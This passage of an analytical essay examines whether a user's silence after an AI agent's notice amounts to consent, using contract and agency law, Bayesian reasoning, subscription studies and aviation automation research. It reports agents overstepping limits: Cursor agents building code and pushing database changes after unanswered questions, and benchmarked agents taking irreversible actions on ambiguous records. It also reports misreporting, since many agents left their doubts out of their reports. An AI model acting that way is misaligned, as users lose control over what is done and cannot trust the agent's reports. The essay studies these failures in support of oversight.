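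Baillie worked around the problem by giving the AI agent a rule to note the time before and after each question, ignore any skip message, and ask again in ordinary text. Users in both threads asked for a simpler fix, a separate message for timeouts, but Cursor decided against it. Its staff wrote that from version 3.10 the AI agent keeps waiting and the question survives a dropped connection, so a skip should only come from a user. They asked people to report any skip that still appeared without a user choosing it.

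Cursor's users had trouble even when they were at their desks. One complained in *askTool timeout should be disableable* that the screen didn't show how much time was left, which made every question feel urgent, and that the timeout had wiped out long answers mid-sentence. According to *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a question could stay on the screen after the timeout, but the program did not pass on answers submitted there. A user could therefore submit "no, don't touch that table" and believe she had stopped something the agent had already done.

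### When silence counts as "no"

Cursor also has a Plan mode, in which the AI agent describes what it would do without changing any files. In February 2026, a user reported in *Wait for Plan mode acceptance by user before continuing* that they had asked to use this mode to build a feature, then ignored Cursor's prompt to confirm the switch. After some minutes, the prompt disappeared and the AI agent built the feature without a plan. Cursor's staff replied that this was a known issue.

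Cursor treated silence as "no". Contract law generally prefers that reading, but here it was the less cautious one, because the question was whether to take a precaution and "no" meant going ahead without it. The coffee assistant would have done the same if it had asked the manager, "Shall I compare other suppliers' prices first?", heard nothing, and placed the order at once. The Cursor user had expressly asked for the precaution at the start, and Cursor let a few minutes of silence override that request.

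Unlike an offeree's refusal, a "no" to an AI agent in the middle of a job may not stop anything, because the agent can find another way to finish. Mercer's suggested instruction for Codex addresses this by telling it to treat silence as a lack of approval and to stop. Anthropic's November setting blocks only the particular tool call and lets the rest of the job continue, so the result depends on what the agent does without that step. If the blocked call would have deleted files, the files remain, but if it would have made a backup before the agent continued, the user may be worse off than if the agent had waited.

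*While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code* describes another Cursor user's trouble inside Plan mode, which exists to prevent the AI agent from building the plan. The agent asked questions about its plan, and they timed out without an answer. It then built the plan, still in Plan mode, and tried to push changes to a database. Cursor's staff thought an old fault might have returned and, for the time being, advised answering the questions before the timeout.

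## Does the contract rule apply between a person and their own AI agent?

The uncle in *Felthouse* wanted the horse for himself, whereas an AI agent that orders coffee is usually doing a job its user gave it. The closer comparison may therefore be agency law, which governs people (agents) who act for others (principals). A principal's silence can be treated as consent more readily than an offeree's, so if agency law is the right comparison, the rule from *Felthouse* may hardly matter for the coffee assistant.

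### A job already given

American courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of the law whose main sections appear in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Under section 2.01, a legal agent has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants him to act.

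Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reprints, extends a legal agent's authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may therefore buy petrol on the principal's account, even if nobody mentioned it.

Suppose the office manager had told a human assistant, "Keep us in coffee; we get through about 10 kg a month." The assistant could then order 10 kg at the usual price without asking anyone. If he messaged her at 4 pm first as a courtesy, her silence would not matter, because his authority came from the instruction. This is the best argument for the agency comparison, and it probably applies to much of what notify-then-act products do. Devin's user, for example, asked for the software change that the plan describes.

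Authority also has limits. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025) gives two examples involving a bike shop owner and his assistant. In the first, the owner gives the assistant $5 and asks for a cup of coffee, but the assistant buys a $12,000 espresso machine on the shop's account, probably without authority. In the second, the owner asks for nothing. The assistant reads in a trade magazine that shop owners like their assistants to fetch coffee, so he buys a $5 cup and has the seller bill the owner. This is probably unauthorised too, because he got the idea from the magazine and not from the owner.

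The magazine example is relevant to the 4 pm notice because the notice comes from the assistant, and authority has to come from the principal. If the manager's instructions don't cover an order, the assistant can't gain authority to place it by announcing it. Only the manager's conduct can give it that authority, so it still matters whether the manager's silence counts as conduct.

### When a principal says nothing

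Under section 1.03 of the Restatement, people can show assent through conduct. Under a comment on that section, which a Texas appeal court quoted in *Panamerican Operating, Inc. v. Maud Smith Estate*, silence can show assent if a reasonable person in the circumstances "would express dissent to the inference that other persons will draw from silence". This test is close to the "duty to speak" in the contract cases, and neither applies to a manager who never saw the notice.

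Silence about past acts can also give authority for later ones. In *Ratification*, DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter (chief drafter), quotes another comment, on section 2.02, under which it is relevant whether the principal knew of similar earlier acts and acquiesced in them. If a manager knew that her human assistant had bought coffee in March, April and May and did not object, the assistant could reasonably think that she wanted him to buy it in June.

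*Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises*, a 2009 Nebraska case that Open Casebook also reprints, concerned how similar the acts must be. Frank Koricic had signed medical forms for his elderly mother, Manda, since 1998. She spoke little English and never objected. When she entered a nursing home in 2005, he signed the admission papers without her in the room, including an optional agreement to arbitrate disputes. The trial judge thought the years of medical forms gave him authority to sign all the papers. The Nebraska Supreme Court disagreed about the arbitration agreement, because the home did not require it for admission and signing it gave up her right to go to court.

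A federal court in Pennsylvania reached the opposite result in 2014 on facts that look similar. John Batz, who was blind, told a nurse that his wife should sign his papers for him. He stayed in the room while she read and signed them, and he said nothing afterwards. The court held that she had authority to sign the arbitration agreement. But the court relied on his request, which his silence did little more than confirm.

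The Restatement defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another" (quoted in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*). The act then has the same effect as if the legal agent had been authorised all along. So ratification can't provide permission during the hour before 5 pm, but the manager could ratify the order the next day.

Courts have disagreed about whether silence is enough to ratify an agent's act. The Washington Supreme Court (1905) held that a principal who expresses no disapproval within a reasonable time ratifies a legal agent's departure from instructions. In that case, months of silence had led the other side to believe that a substitution was satisfactory. This is about as favourable to notify-then-act as agency law gets. DeMott starts from the opposite position, that a principal who stays silent has not yet indicated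 consent, even if she knows all the material facts. Her silence can become consent if past dealings give her reason to know that the third party will take it that way, or if she keeps the benefit of the act.

On either view, the principal must know what she is approving. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification* jury instruction requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events. The Arkansas Supreme Court applied a similar requirement in *Martin v. Hickman* (1897), where a man's legal agent had exceeded his authority in buying property for him. The man took the property and sold it, but the court held that this was not ratification because he learned of the problem only after the sale.

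A person who knows about an act and takes a great deal of money from it may still not have consented to it. In *BPX Operating Company v. Strickhausen*, a Supreme Court of Texas case, Margaret Strickhausen's lease barred an energy company from pooling her land with neighbouring tracts without her "express written consent". The company pooled it anyway and then asked her to sign a ratification. She never signed, but she banked more than $700,000 in royalty cheques calculated on the pooled basis. The company argued that she had therefore accepted the pooling.

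By five votes to four, the judges refused to treat the cheques as conclusive proof of ratification and sent the case back for trial. Implied ratification requires conduct that clearly shows an intention to ratify, and her lawyer had repeatedly told the company that she would not ratify without a favourable settlement. The close vote suggests that keeping the money was strong evidence against her. She could answer it because she had objected on record, which someone who merely stays silent has not done.

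Some European legal systems let the third party press the principal for an answer. DeMott reports that in Germany a third party can ask the principal to say whether she adopts the contract, and two weeks without a reply count as a refusal. One version of the Principles of European Contract Law, a set of model rules, instead bound a principal who did not reply in time. A later text went back to treating no reply as refusal. Experts in agency law have therefore also disagreed about how to treat silence.

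### Software is not a legal agent

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between one "person" and another, in which the second consents to act for the first. Software is not a legal person, so it can't consent or owe an agent's duties. A human assistant who exceeds his authority breaches a duty under section 8.09 and may have to compensate his employer, but the coffee assistant has no money to pay compensation.

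American legislators addressed contracts made by software in a separate statute, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* says that every state except New York has adopted it. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can act without a person reviewing each step, which covers much simpler software than today's AI agents. Under section 14, as enacted in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. Section 9 covers when an electronic record counts as a particular person's act. The act's official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results.

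So the office probably owes the supplier $180, even if the manager was in a meeting and never saw the notice. Her defense seems weaker than it would be if a human assistant had placed the order, because she could then argue that the assistant had no authority to buy the coffee. That argument is hard to make about a tool.

That still doesn't show that she gave permission. According to a document on UETA from the Alaska Legislature, the act is not a general contracting statute and leaves the ordinary rules of contract alone. Its purpose was to stop people from attacking a contract merely because it was electronic. The supplier can rely on the order, but if the manager complains to the company that makes the assistant, section 14 helps neither the manager nor the company.

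### Who benefits when silence counts as yes?

The reasons for letting a principal's silence bind her mostly concern other people. Harris, in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, asks how silence can bind a principal when contract law requires a show of assent. After studying fifteen Supreme Court cases, Harris concludes that the answer lies in agency law, which makes principals responsible for those who act for them. DeMott explains that the law tries to stop a principal from unfairly waiting to see how the market moves before deciding whether to ratify. Waiting would give her a free option, like the grocery seller's in *Cole*, while the third party might pass up other deals.

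These reasons are much weaker between a person and her own software. The supplier is already protected, because using the tool binds the office whether or not the manager ratifies anything. The assistant needs no protection, because it loses nothing by waiting and no one can sue it. The remaining reason is fairness to the provider, the company that makes the assistant. This can matter if, for instance, the manager drank the coffee for a year and then demanded her money back. But a provider can usually protect itself by having the software ask her.

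The provider's interests also don't fully match the user's. A human assistant who knows that his manager is in a meeting until 5:30 can wait until 5:45, but in many AI products the provider sets the length of the window, often with one default for everybody. A provider that charges by usage earns more when an agent keeps working than when it stops to ask. This is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence of bad faith. Anthropic's developer said the Claude Code timer was a response to users' complaints about stalled jobs, and a provider whose product keeps guessing wrong will lose customers.

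The conflict is more direct when Amazon's assistant buys something on Amazon, because the same company runs the assistant and profits from the sale. Section 8.01 of the Restatement requires a legal agent to be loyal, and section 8.03 forbids the agent from dealing with the principal on behalf of an adverse party. Under section 8.06, the principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach these duties, but the agent must act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose the material facts. Her consent must also concern a specific act, or a specified type of act that she could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. Suppose the coffee supplier paid the assistant's provider 5% of every order. If the provider were a legal agent and the notice left out the $9 commission, even a typed "yes" from the manager would not excuse the provider for taking it.

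Agency law lets a legal agent act without asking within the scope of his job, but once his own interests are involved, it requires more of him than contract law requires of an offeror.

It can also be hard to tell who the provider of an AI agent is, whereas a principal who hires a person knows whom to blame. Thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026 pointed out that one task may combine a model, plugins, stored data and outside services that different parties maintain. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026), this makes it harder to identify who controlled a decision and who should answer for it.

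### Acts outside the job

Suppose the assistant's message had been, "I will buy a $12,000 espresso machine at 5 pm unless you say no." Nobody asked for a machine, so the agency argument no longer applies. The message resembles a new offer, though it isn't literally one. The assistant is proposing an obligation the office never discussed and leaving the manager to refuse it, as the uncle did in his letter to his nephew. The reason for not counting silence as acceptance is the same in both cases.

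Under either body of law, failing to answer an unread message of this kind gives no permission. The answers could differ if she read it and did nothing. An offeree can ignore a letter he has read, but the Washington judges might have expected a principal to speak up. That seems reasonable to expect of someone who chose and instructed her legal agent, and less reasonable if she only switched on a product with a timer she didn't choose.

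The limits of an AI agent's job are often unclear, and AI agents don't always notice when they reach them. Under the previous Restatement of Agency, a legal agent who should realise that an instruction could have conflicting meanings ordinarily has no authority to act on it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites that rule and tests something similar. In one task, a user asks an AI agent to "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". The search shows one reservation but gives the number of matches as two. Across 16 tasks of this kind, 23 of 36 older AI agents took the irreversible action in more than half of their runs. When the search listed both records, only six did. The newest Claude and GPT models looked at the second record and never took the irreversible action in either condition.

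Zhao and colleagues propose that an AI agent may act on a doubtful assumption if it has checked the assumption, if the user has settled it, or if the agent tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. The third condition resembles acting first and then giving the user a chance to object. They tested it on 13 of the older AI agents by making the action reversible. Twelve acted, and 11 of them told the user about the second record in at most half of the runs in which they acted. If the agent's report leaves out the doubt, the user's silence can't ratify much, because she doesn't know the one fact that might have made her object.

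### Two histories of the same order

The eel-skin company's silence counted as acceptance because of what had happened with earlier shipments. Whether a long run of unanswered notices gives an AI agent permission for its next action likewise depends on what the history contains. An agent can build up such a history quickly, and its developers may be tempted to treat it as permission.

In the first history, the assistant sends the manager a notice each month from January to May. She doesn't reply, and 10 kg of coffee arrives each time. The staff drink it, and she approves five invoices for $180 that name the assistant as the buyer.

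In the second case, the same five notices go to a chat channel that the manager muted in December, and nobody opens them. The deliveries go to a basement storeroom that no one uses, and the company card is charged automatically. By June there are 50 kg of coffee in the basement, the office has spent $900, and the manager has been buying coffee for the kitchen herself.

The assistant's log could be the same in both cases, with five notices, five timeouts and five orders. In June the assistant sends a sixth notice, and again she does not reply.

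| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Notices answered | None | None |
| Did the manager know about the orders? | Yes, from the invoices | No |
| What happened to the coffee | Staff drank it | It stayed in the basement |
| Who approved payment | The manager, each month | Nobody |
| Does the sixth silence support an order? | Yes, for a similar one | No |

The first history is equally strong under contract law and agency law. It has the features of the successful contract claims, such as completed and paid transactions that resemble the new one, and it meets the agency test because the manager knew about the earlier orders and went along with them.

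The evidence of approval is her use of the coffee and her payment for it. An offeror can write any number of letters, but he can't make the other person drink the coffee and approve the bill. California's jury instructions, in Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, refer to conduct "inconsistent with any reasonable intention" other than approval. Paying one invoice may not meet that standard, since she might have paid to avoid a quarrel with the supplier. Paying five in a row without a word to anyone is much harder to explain as anything but approval.

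The case for acceptance would be weaker if the accounts department had paid the invoices and the manager thought a colleague was ordering the coffee. Her position would then be closer to that of the buyer in *Martin v. Hickman*, who used the property before he knew the facts. It would also be weaker if she had written in March, "Ask me before you order," because drinking the April delivery would then show only that she didn't want to waste it. Strickhausen's cheques are a similar case. Even the strongest version of the argument supports only further orders of the same kind. Five orders of 10 kg don't cover an order of 100 kg, just as Frank Koricic's years of medical forms did not cover an arbitration agreement.

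If the manager learned about the orders only from invoices, she has accepted the monthly purchase, but it isn't clear that her silence after the notices meant anything, because she may not know that she could stop an order by replying. The best evidence that she does know would be a month in which she said no and no coffee came. After that, both sides have seen that a no stops the order and silence lets it go ahead, so her silence in the other months looks like a choice.

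The second history can't show any of this. A course of dealing needs an understanding that both parties share, and a timeout involves only one of them. The assistant wrote the notice, started the clock, placed the order and recorded that nobody had objected. Its log would have been the same if nobody had been in the office to read the notice. More timeouts don't help, just as sending more letters that the nephew never opened would not have helped the uncle.

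Treating silence as approval would also do the most harm with users who never read the notices, because an AI agent that acts more freely after each unanswered notice would gain freedom fastest with them.

If the manager was careless to mute the channel, agency law might hold her responsible to the coffee supplier. The Texas court in *Panamerican* explained that a principal can create apparent authority through a lack of ordinary care. But apparent authority protects third parties who reasonably trusted appearances, and it gives the assistant no reason to think she wanted the coffee.

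### A rule the user states

The manager could avoid this question by telling the agent, for example, "For coffee under $200, no reply means go ahead." Even her first silence would then count as approval, on the reasoning Peter Gibson LJ suggested in *Selectmove*. In agency terms, she would have given actual authority in advance, on the condition that she doesn't object. She would also have accepted the risk of missing a notice, knowing roughly how much that could cost her.

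The assistant can't impose the rule on her. Ending every notice with "No reply means go ahead" has no more effect than the uncle's letter, however often she receives it. But she could adopt the rule without formally agreeing to it. Suppose she answers the February notice with "Fine, but get decaf this time", and in March she doesn't reply and drinks the coffee. She has then seen the rule and started to use it, so a reasonable person could take her silence in April as a yes.

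Authority given by a stated rule can end. Under section 3.10 of the Restatement, a principal can take back actual authority whatever the two of them agreed, and the change takes effect when the legal agent has notice of it. A manager who only complains to a colleague has therefore not withdrawn the assistant's authority, because the assistant has no notice. Under section 3.09, which matters more for software that runs for months, authority also ends when circumstances change so that the legal agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree. If the company sends everyone to work from home in July, a human assistant would stop ordering coffee without waiting for instructions. Software will stop only if it has access to that information and someone has designed it to check.

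### Asked first or told afterwards

A survey in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people care a good deal about whether an AI agent follows a stated rule, even when it does the job correctly. The 30 participants were students and professionals familiar with such systems. Each read four records of a simulated week in which an AI agent helped a user with tasks such as grocery shopping. Imagining that they were the user, they rated their trust in the agent from 1 to 5 after Days 2, 4 and 7.

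In one example, a user taking a language class lets an AI agent book 15-minute review sessions in her calendar. On Day 1 she tells it to always get her confirmation first. On Day 2 it proposes a session, she approves, and it books that session. On Day 3 she repeats the instruction. On Day 4 it books a session without asking and then tells her. The slot is free, and she can delete the booking at any time.

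Average trust in an AI agent fell by 1.86 points when the agent switched from following the user's preference to ignoring it, and rose by only 1.27 when it switched back. Where the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated its last action as appropriate. One participant noted that there was no guarantee the agent wouldn't behave badly again.

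Whether participants wanted the AI agent to ask first depended on what the user had told it. Some of the imaginary users had told it to go ahead without checking, and one participant stopped trusting it after it "asked the user again twice". Participants also chose between slightly incomplete help that followed the user's preference and complete help that ignored it. They chose the incomplete help 68% of the time when the user had required approval, but only 15% when she had delegated the task. Acting without permission annoyed them more than asking too often. What they would have wanted themselves seemed to matter little, since they favoured the agent that followed the user's instruction about as often when they would have given a different one.

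These results fit the two histories fairly well. Trust depended on what the user had said and on how the AI agent had behaved since, and one departure from the rule reduced trust more than a return to it restored. However, the participants read about a week in one sitting, with nothing at stake, and there were only 30 of them, all already familiar with these systems and so not typical users.

The survey also asked participants how they would want the next task handled if it were really theirs. The AI agent could propose it and wait for them to accept (ask-and-wait), or go ahead without asking and tell them afterwards (act-then-tell). The survey didn't offer the option of notice with time to object, so participants who would have been happy with an hour to say no had to pick one of the other two.

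## How much does a user's silence reveal?

The people in that survey had read the imaginary user's instructions, so they knew what she wanted. An AI agent whose notice goes unanswered has to estimate what its user wants. A missing reply usually makes it somewhat more likely that the user wants the action, since she might have objected otherwise. The size of the increase depends on how reliably she would have objected to an unwanted action, and in many realistic cases it is small.

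### Counting the silences

Suppose the coffee assistant sends 1,000 notices, and the office manager wants 900 of the orders, meaning that she would approve them if she read the notice and thought about it briefly. Suppose also that she never objects to an order she wants, and that she sees the notice and objects in time to 27 of the 100 orders she doesn't want. Then 973 notices go unanswered, 900 for orders she wants and 73 for orders she doesn't, so she wants the order in 92.5% of the cases where she is silent.

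The same count works for any numbers. Call w the chance that the user wants the action, as estimated before she has had a chance to reply, and q the chance that a user who doesn't want it sees the notice and objects in time. A wanted action followed by silence has probability w, and an unwanted action followed by silence has probability (1 − w)(1 − q). The chance that she wants the action, given that she said nothing, is the first as a share of the two together:

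w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − q))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If q is 0, perhaps because the notice went to a muted channel, the result is w, so the assistant has learned nothing. If q is 1, silence proves that she wants the action. For values between 0 and 1, silence multiplies the odds that she wants it by 1/(1 − q). With q at 0.27, odds of 9 to 1 become about 12 to 1.

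An objection arrives in time only if the manager sees the notice, realises that she doesn't want the order, and says so. Suppose she would object to nine in ten unwanted orders if she saw the notice in time. If she sees 30% of notices in time, q is 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27, as in the example. If she sees 95% of them, q is 0.855, and silence raises the chance that she wants the coffee from 90% to about 98.4%. About one in 13 unanswered orders is unwanted in the first case, and about one in 63 in the second.

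An assistant that can tell whether she opened the message can estimate what she wants more accurately than by using either average. In the first case, if she opened the notice and said nothing, the chance that she wants the order is about 98.9%. If she never opened it, the chance is still 90%. The 92.5% figure is a weighted average of the two, and a product that records only "no reply" can't separate them.

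The assumption that she never objects to an order she wants makes little difference here. If she also turned down 5% of the orders she wanted, say because she misread the price, the 92.5% would fall to 92.1%. The assumption matters a great deal for people who usually reply when they agree, as the end of this section explains.

### Figures from Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some idea of the size of w and q for a coding agent, though nobody can look them up for a particular user. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single step. Taken at face value, these rates make w about 0.61 for a plan and 0.97 for a single step.

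Anthropic also had an outside vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger was visible in the text. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

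| | w | q | Chance she wants it, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee order, manager often misses notices | 90% | 27% | 92.5% |
| Coffee order, manager usually sees them | 90% | 85.5% | 98.4% |
| Coding plan, user often misses it | 61% | 27% | 68% |
| Coding plan, user objects as rarely as the testers did | 61% | 13.6% | 64% |
| Single coding step, same rate of objection | 97% | 13.6% | 97.4% |

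The third row is the most worrying for products that start work on a plan after a short wait, because nearly a third of the plans that went ahead on silence would be unwanted. The last row's result looks safe mainly because the figure was already high before the agent asked. Silence added less than half a percentage point to reach 97.4%.

Anthropic's figures cover only prompts that somebody answered, so the 39% and the 3% are rejections by people who had the prompt on their screens. The figures don't measure how many users would miss a notice with a deadline, which is a large part of q. If an AI agent showed the planted command in such a notice, only 30% of users saw it in time, and those users were as inattentive as the testers, q would be about 0.04.

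On the other hand, a user has to answer a permission prompt before work can continue, so she learns to click yes. A notice that needs no answer doesn't teach that habit, and someone who reads it may read it more carefully. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command than most users, though they knew that somebody was evaluating them. I don't know which effect is bigger, and neither does a company that hasn't tested its own notices.

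Rejection rates are also an imperfect guide to what users want. A user may reject a plan because she wants one file left alone, yet be happy with the rest. Many approvals are probably reflex clicks. If users approve everything they want, the share of requests they reject is (1 − w) × q, the share of steps they don't want times the share of those they catch. A 3% rejection rate then means that 3% of steps are unwanted if users catch every one, but about 22% if they catch only 13.6%, as the testers did. A share of 22% seems too high for the routine steps of a job the user asked for, but the rejection rate alone can't rule it out.

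The same calculation shows that users must read plans more carefully than the testers read commands. If q were 13.6% for plans, users would reject only 13.6% of them even if they disliked every one, but they rejected 39%. If users rejected 90% of the plans they didn't want, w for plans would be about 0.57 instead of 0.61, and the 68% in the table would fall to 64%.

Users also choose which prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. These users are prompted only for requests their rules don't cover, so a 3% rejection rate for those requests may not hold for everything the agent does.

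### Five silences in a row

Counting each silence as new evidence assumes that each notice gives the manager a fresh chance to object. Suppose she has ignored five notices about the same monthly order, and each time had a 27% chance of objecting if she didn't want it. If she didn't want the order, the chance of her staying silent all five times would be 0.73⁵, or about 21%. Five silences would then raise the probability that she wants the order from 90% to about 97.7%.

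But her chances of objecting to each notice are probably not independent. Suppose the 27% is an average across managers, 27% of whom read every notice and object to every unwanted order, while the other 73% have muted the channel. The first silence rules out the unhappy managers who read their notices. The next four rule out nobody else, so the figure stays at 92.5% however many notices the assistant sends. The second history, with its basement full of coffee, is an example.

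Silence reveals less as users get used to notices. At the testers' early rate of 17%, one silence would raise a 90% probability to 91.6%, but at their later rate of 5%, only to 90.5%. An AI agent that sends more notices may therefore get less information from each one.

### Subscribers who keep paying

Subscriptions are a good place to study inaction, because a subscriber who does nothing goes on paying. But it is hard to tell people who want the service from people who haven't got round to cancelling. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses payment card replacements to distinguish them. When a card expires or goes missing, the replacement has new details, and the subscriber usually has to enter them to keep the service, so for a short time doing nothing ends the subscription.

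One study followed about 635,000 subscriptions to ten services in the United States, in entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers, through payment card replacements 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. In an ordinary month, the share of the original subscribers still paying fell by 2 percentage points. In the two months around a replacement, it fell by 8 points a month. Spending on groceries and petrol with the new cards recovered fully, so most of the drop probably did not come from people switching to another card.

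Einav and colleagues estimated how often subscribers consider whether to keep a service, using a model in which someone who has stopped valuing it cancels only in a month when she is paying attention. On average, subscribers paid attention in about 18% of months, ranging from 4% to 50% across the ten services. For one service, the model predicts that a typical subscriber stays 14.2 months, compared with 3.9 months if she always paid attention.

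A second model, in which subscribers always pay attention but find cancelling a nuisance, fits the data nearly as well. Einav and colleagues think inattention matters more but call their evidence circumstantial. An AI agent needs a different remedy in each case, because a bigger "no" button helps users who find objecting a nuisance but not those who never looked.

*Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) describes an experiment that also covered people before they subscribed. Between May and August 2018, about 1.4 million readers who reached the paywall of a large European newspaper saw one of several randomly assigned trial offers. Some trials became paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, while others ended unless the reader renewed. The trials lasted two or four weeks and cost nothing or €0.99. Afterwards, everyone could subscribe at the same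 price, which rose to €34.99 a month.

The trials that ended by themselves show roughly how many people wanted to pay. Compared with that baseline, at least 23% of the people who took the renewing trial were subscribed in the month after it only because it renewed. Judging by how quickly this surplus shrank as they cancelled, someone who wanted to leave had about an 85% chance each month of staying subscribed through inertia. At that rate, one in seven of those who wanted to leave would still be paying a year later.

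The two studies used different methods and put the monthly chance that an unwilling subscriber acts at about 18% and 15%. If q is 0.15, a month of silence would raise the chance that someone wants her subscription from 90% to only 91.4%. I would not apply these numbers directly to AI agents.

Cancelling the newspaper meant phoning, writing or using a contact page, which is much more work than typing "no" in a chat. But the subscribers had a month to cancel and €34.99 at stake, while the coffee notice allows an hour.

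Subscribers' use of the service was better evidence of whether they wanted it than their silence. More than half of the people who stayed subscribed after an auto-renewing trial did not visit the newspaper's site in the following two weeks. Similarly, an assistant would learn more from whether anyone drinks the coffee than from another unanswered notice.

Readers in the experiment who saw the renewing offer were 35% less likely to take any subscription during the trial period, and 23% fewer of them ever subscribed over the whole study. Miller and colleagues estimate that about 46% of readers are prone to inertia and that more than nine in ten of those know it. Most people who expect to forget to cancel seem to protect themselves by not signing up.

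That protection depends on having a choice beforehand. A user who turns on a timer herself has presumably considered whether she will miss it, while the Claude Code users who got one by default in July had no such chance. Even when users choose freely, a company may end up relying on the people whose silence reveals least. Miller and colleagues estimate that the readers who did take the renewing trial were up to 30% more likely to be inert than readers in general, and that those who wrongly expected to cancel on time were up to five times overrepresented.

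### Approving each action or only vetoing

Engineers who study aircraft have compared ask-and-wait with notify-then-act for decades, under the names management by consent and management by exception.

Even when a system asks before acting, the user's approval may not be informed. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents under air traffic control instructions. In each descent, either the instruction's goals were incompatible or the automation carried the instruction out inappropriately. Pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially when short of time, and so didn't stop what the automation proposed. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

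Every pilot in that study worked by consent, so it can't show whether a veto would have been worse, but it does show that a yes can also be weak evidence. The formula applies to approvals as well, with q as the chance that someone who wouldn't want the action notices the problem and refuses. Unlike silence, a click also proves that the person was there.

*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred automation that acts only with their consent, mostly because it kept them in control. They shifted towards automation that acts unless vetoed when time was short, the workload was high or the task was not critical. Pilots who are short of time or have a high workload are also the least able to watch for actions to veto.

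*Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) compared management by consent with management by exception for people supervising several simulated unmanned aircraft. Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, reports that consent led to more efficient missions and gave operators a better understanding of what was going on, and that a 2004 follow-up by Ruff and other colleagues found a higher workload and worse performance under exception. Although the operator has fewer buttons to press under exception, her workload is higher because she has to keep checking a machine that acts unless she stops it.

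Reynolds's own experiment is the closest to a countdown. Twenty-four students, eight each from pilot training, air traffic control and human factors, flew a simulated unmanned aircraft in both modes. The aircraft took 15 pictures on each flight, and software marked vehicles as threats with 80% reliability. Under consent, the student accepted or rejected each picture. Under exception, the computer processed the picture after 15 seconds unless the student stepped in, and a hold button restarted the countdown.

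Reynolds found no significant differences among the groups in performance, workload or awareness of the situation, but with eight people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Results are also a poor way to judge a veto. A student who fell asleep in the exception mode would still have got about 12 of the 15 pictures right, because the software was right that often. A respectable score therefore doesn't show that a silent student agreed with the software's choices.

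Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, found an advantage of the veto and a hint of a drawback. Twelve operators each supervised four simulated armed aircraft, with 19 targets to destroy in 30 minutes. Three operators managed by exception, meaning the aircraft armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it. The other nine gave the commands to arm and fire themselves, with varying amounts of planning help. Aircraft managed by exception spent the least time waiting for an operator's attention.

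During the missions, messages cancelled some targets, and the operator had to keep the aircraft from firing on them. The results don't establish that a veto causes more wrong strikes, although according to the report's summary, operators working by exception wrongly destroyed more targets. There were only eight such errors in the whole experiment, seven in the busier of two sessions, and the differences between the levels of automation were not statistically significant. The operators who did everything by hand also seemed to make more of these errors than those with some planning help.

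The operators under exception do not seem to have been idle. They answered side questions as slowly as the operators working by hand, and Mitchell and colleagues think this was because they had to work harder to keep track of actions they weren't taking themselves. A user whose AI agent acts when a timer runs out may have to do the same work if she wants her silence to mean something.

Mitchell and colleagues also mention the US Army's Patriot missile system, which crews often ran in a notify-then-act mode. During the Iraq war, the system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people.

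An operator may also see a problem and still not object. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied plans for air traffic control in which aircraft would choose more of their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions. Controllers would find it hard to justify stepping in early, because the problem might resolve itself, but if they waited, they would have little time to fix it. The manager faces a milder version of this dilemma if she half-suspects at 4:10 pm that there is still coffee in the cupboard, since she may not finish checking until 5:05.

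### Learning what one person's silence means

The formula so far assumes that the user never replies when she agrees, but many people do. Suppose the manager answers "yes" to 80% of the orders she wants and still objects to 27% of those she doesn't. Out of 1,000 notices, 180 for wanted orders and 73 for unwanted ones go unanswered. When she is silent, the chance that she wants the order is therefore only 71%, down from 90% before the assistant asked. Madden's silence about the pinto beans likewise counted against agreement in court, because he and Vogt had always agreed expressly before.

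A learner can allow for this by giving each person two numbers: how often she stays silent when she approves, and how often she stays silent when she doesn't. Call them a and b. The chance that she wants the action, given silence, is then:

w × a / (w × a + (1 − w) × b)

Setting a = 1 and b = 1 − q gives the earlier formula. Silence is evidence for yes when a is larger than b, evidence for no when b is larger, and not evidence either way when they are equal.

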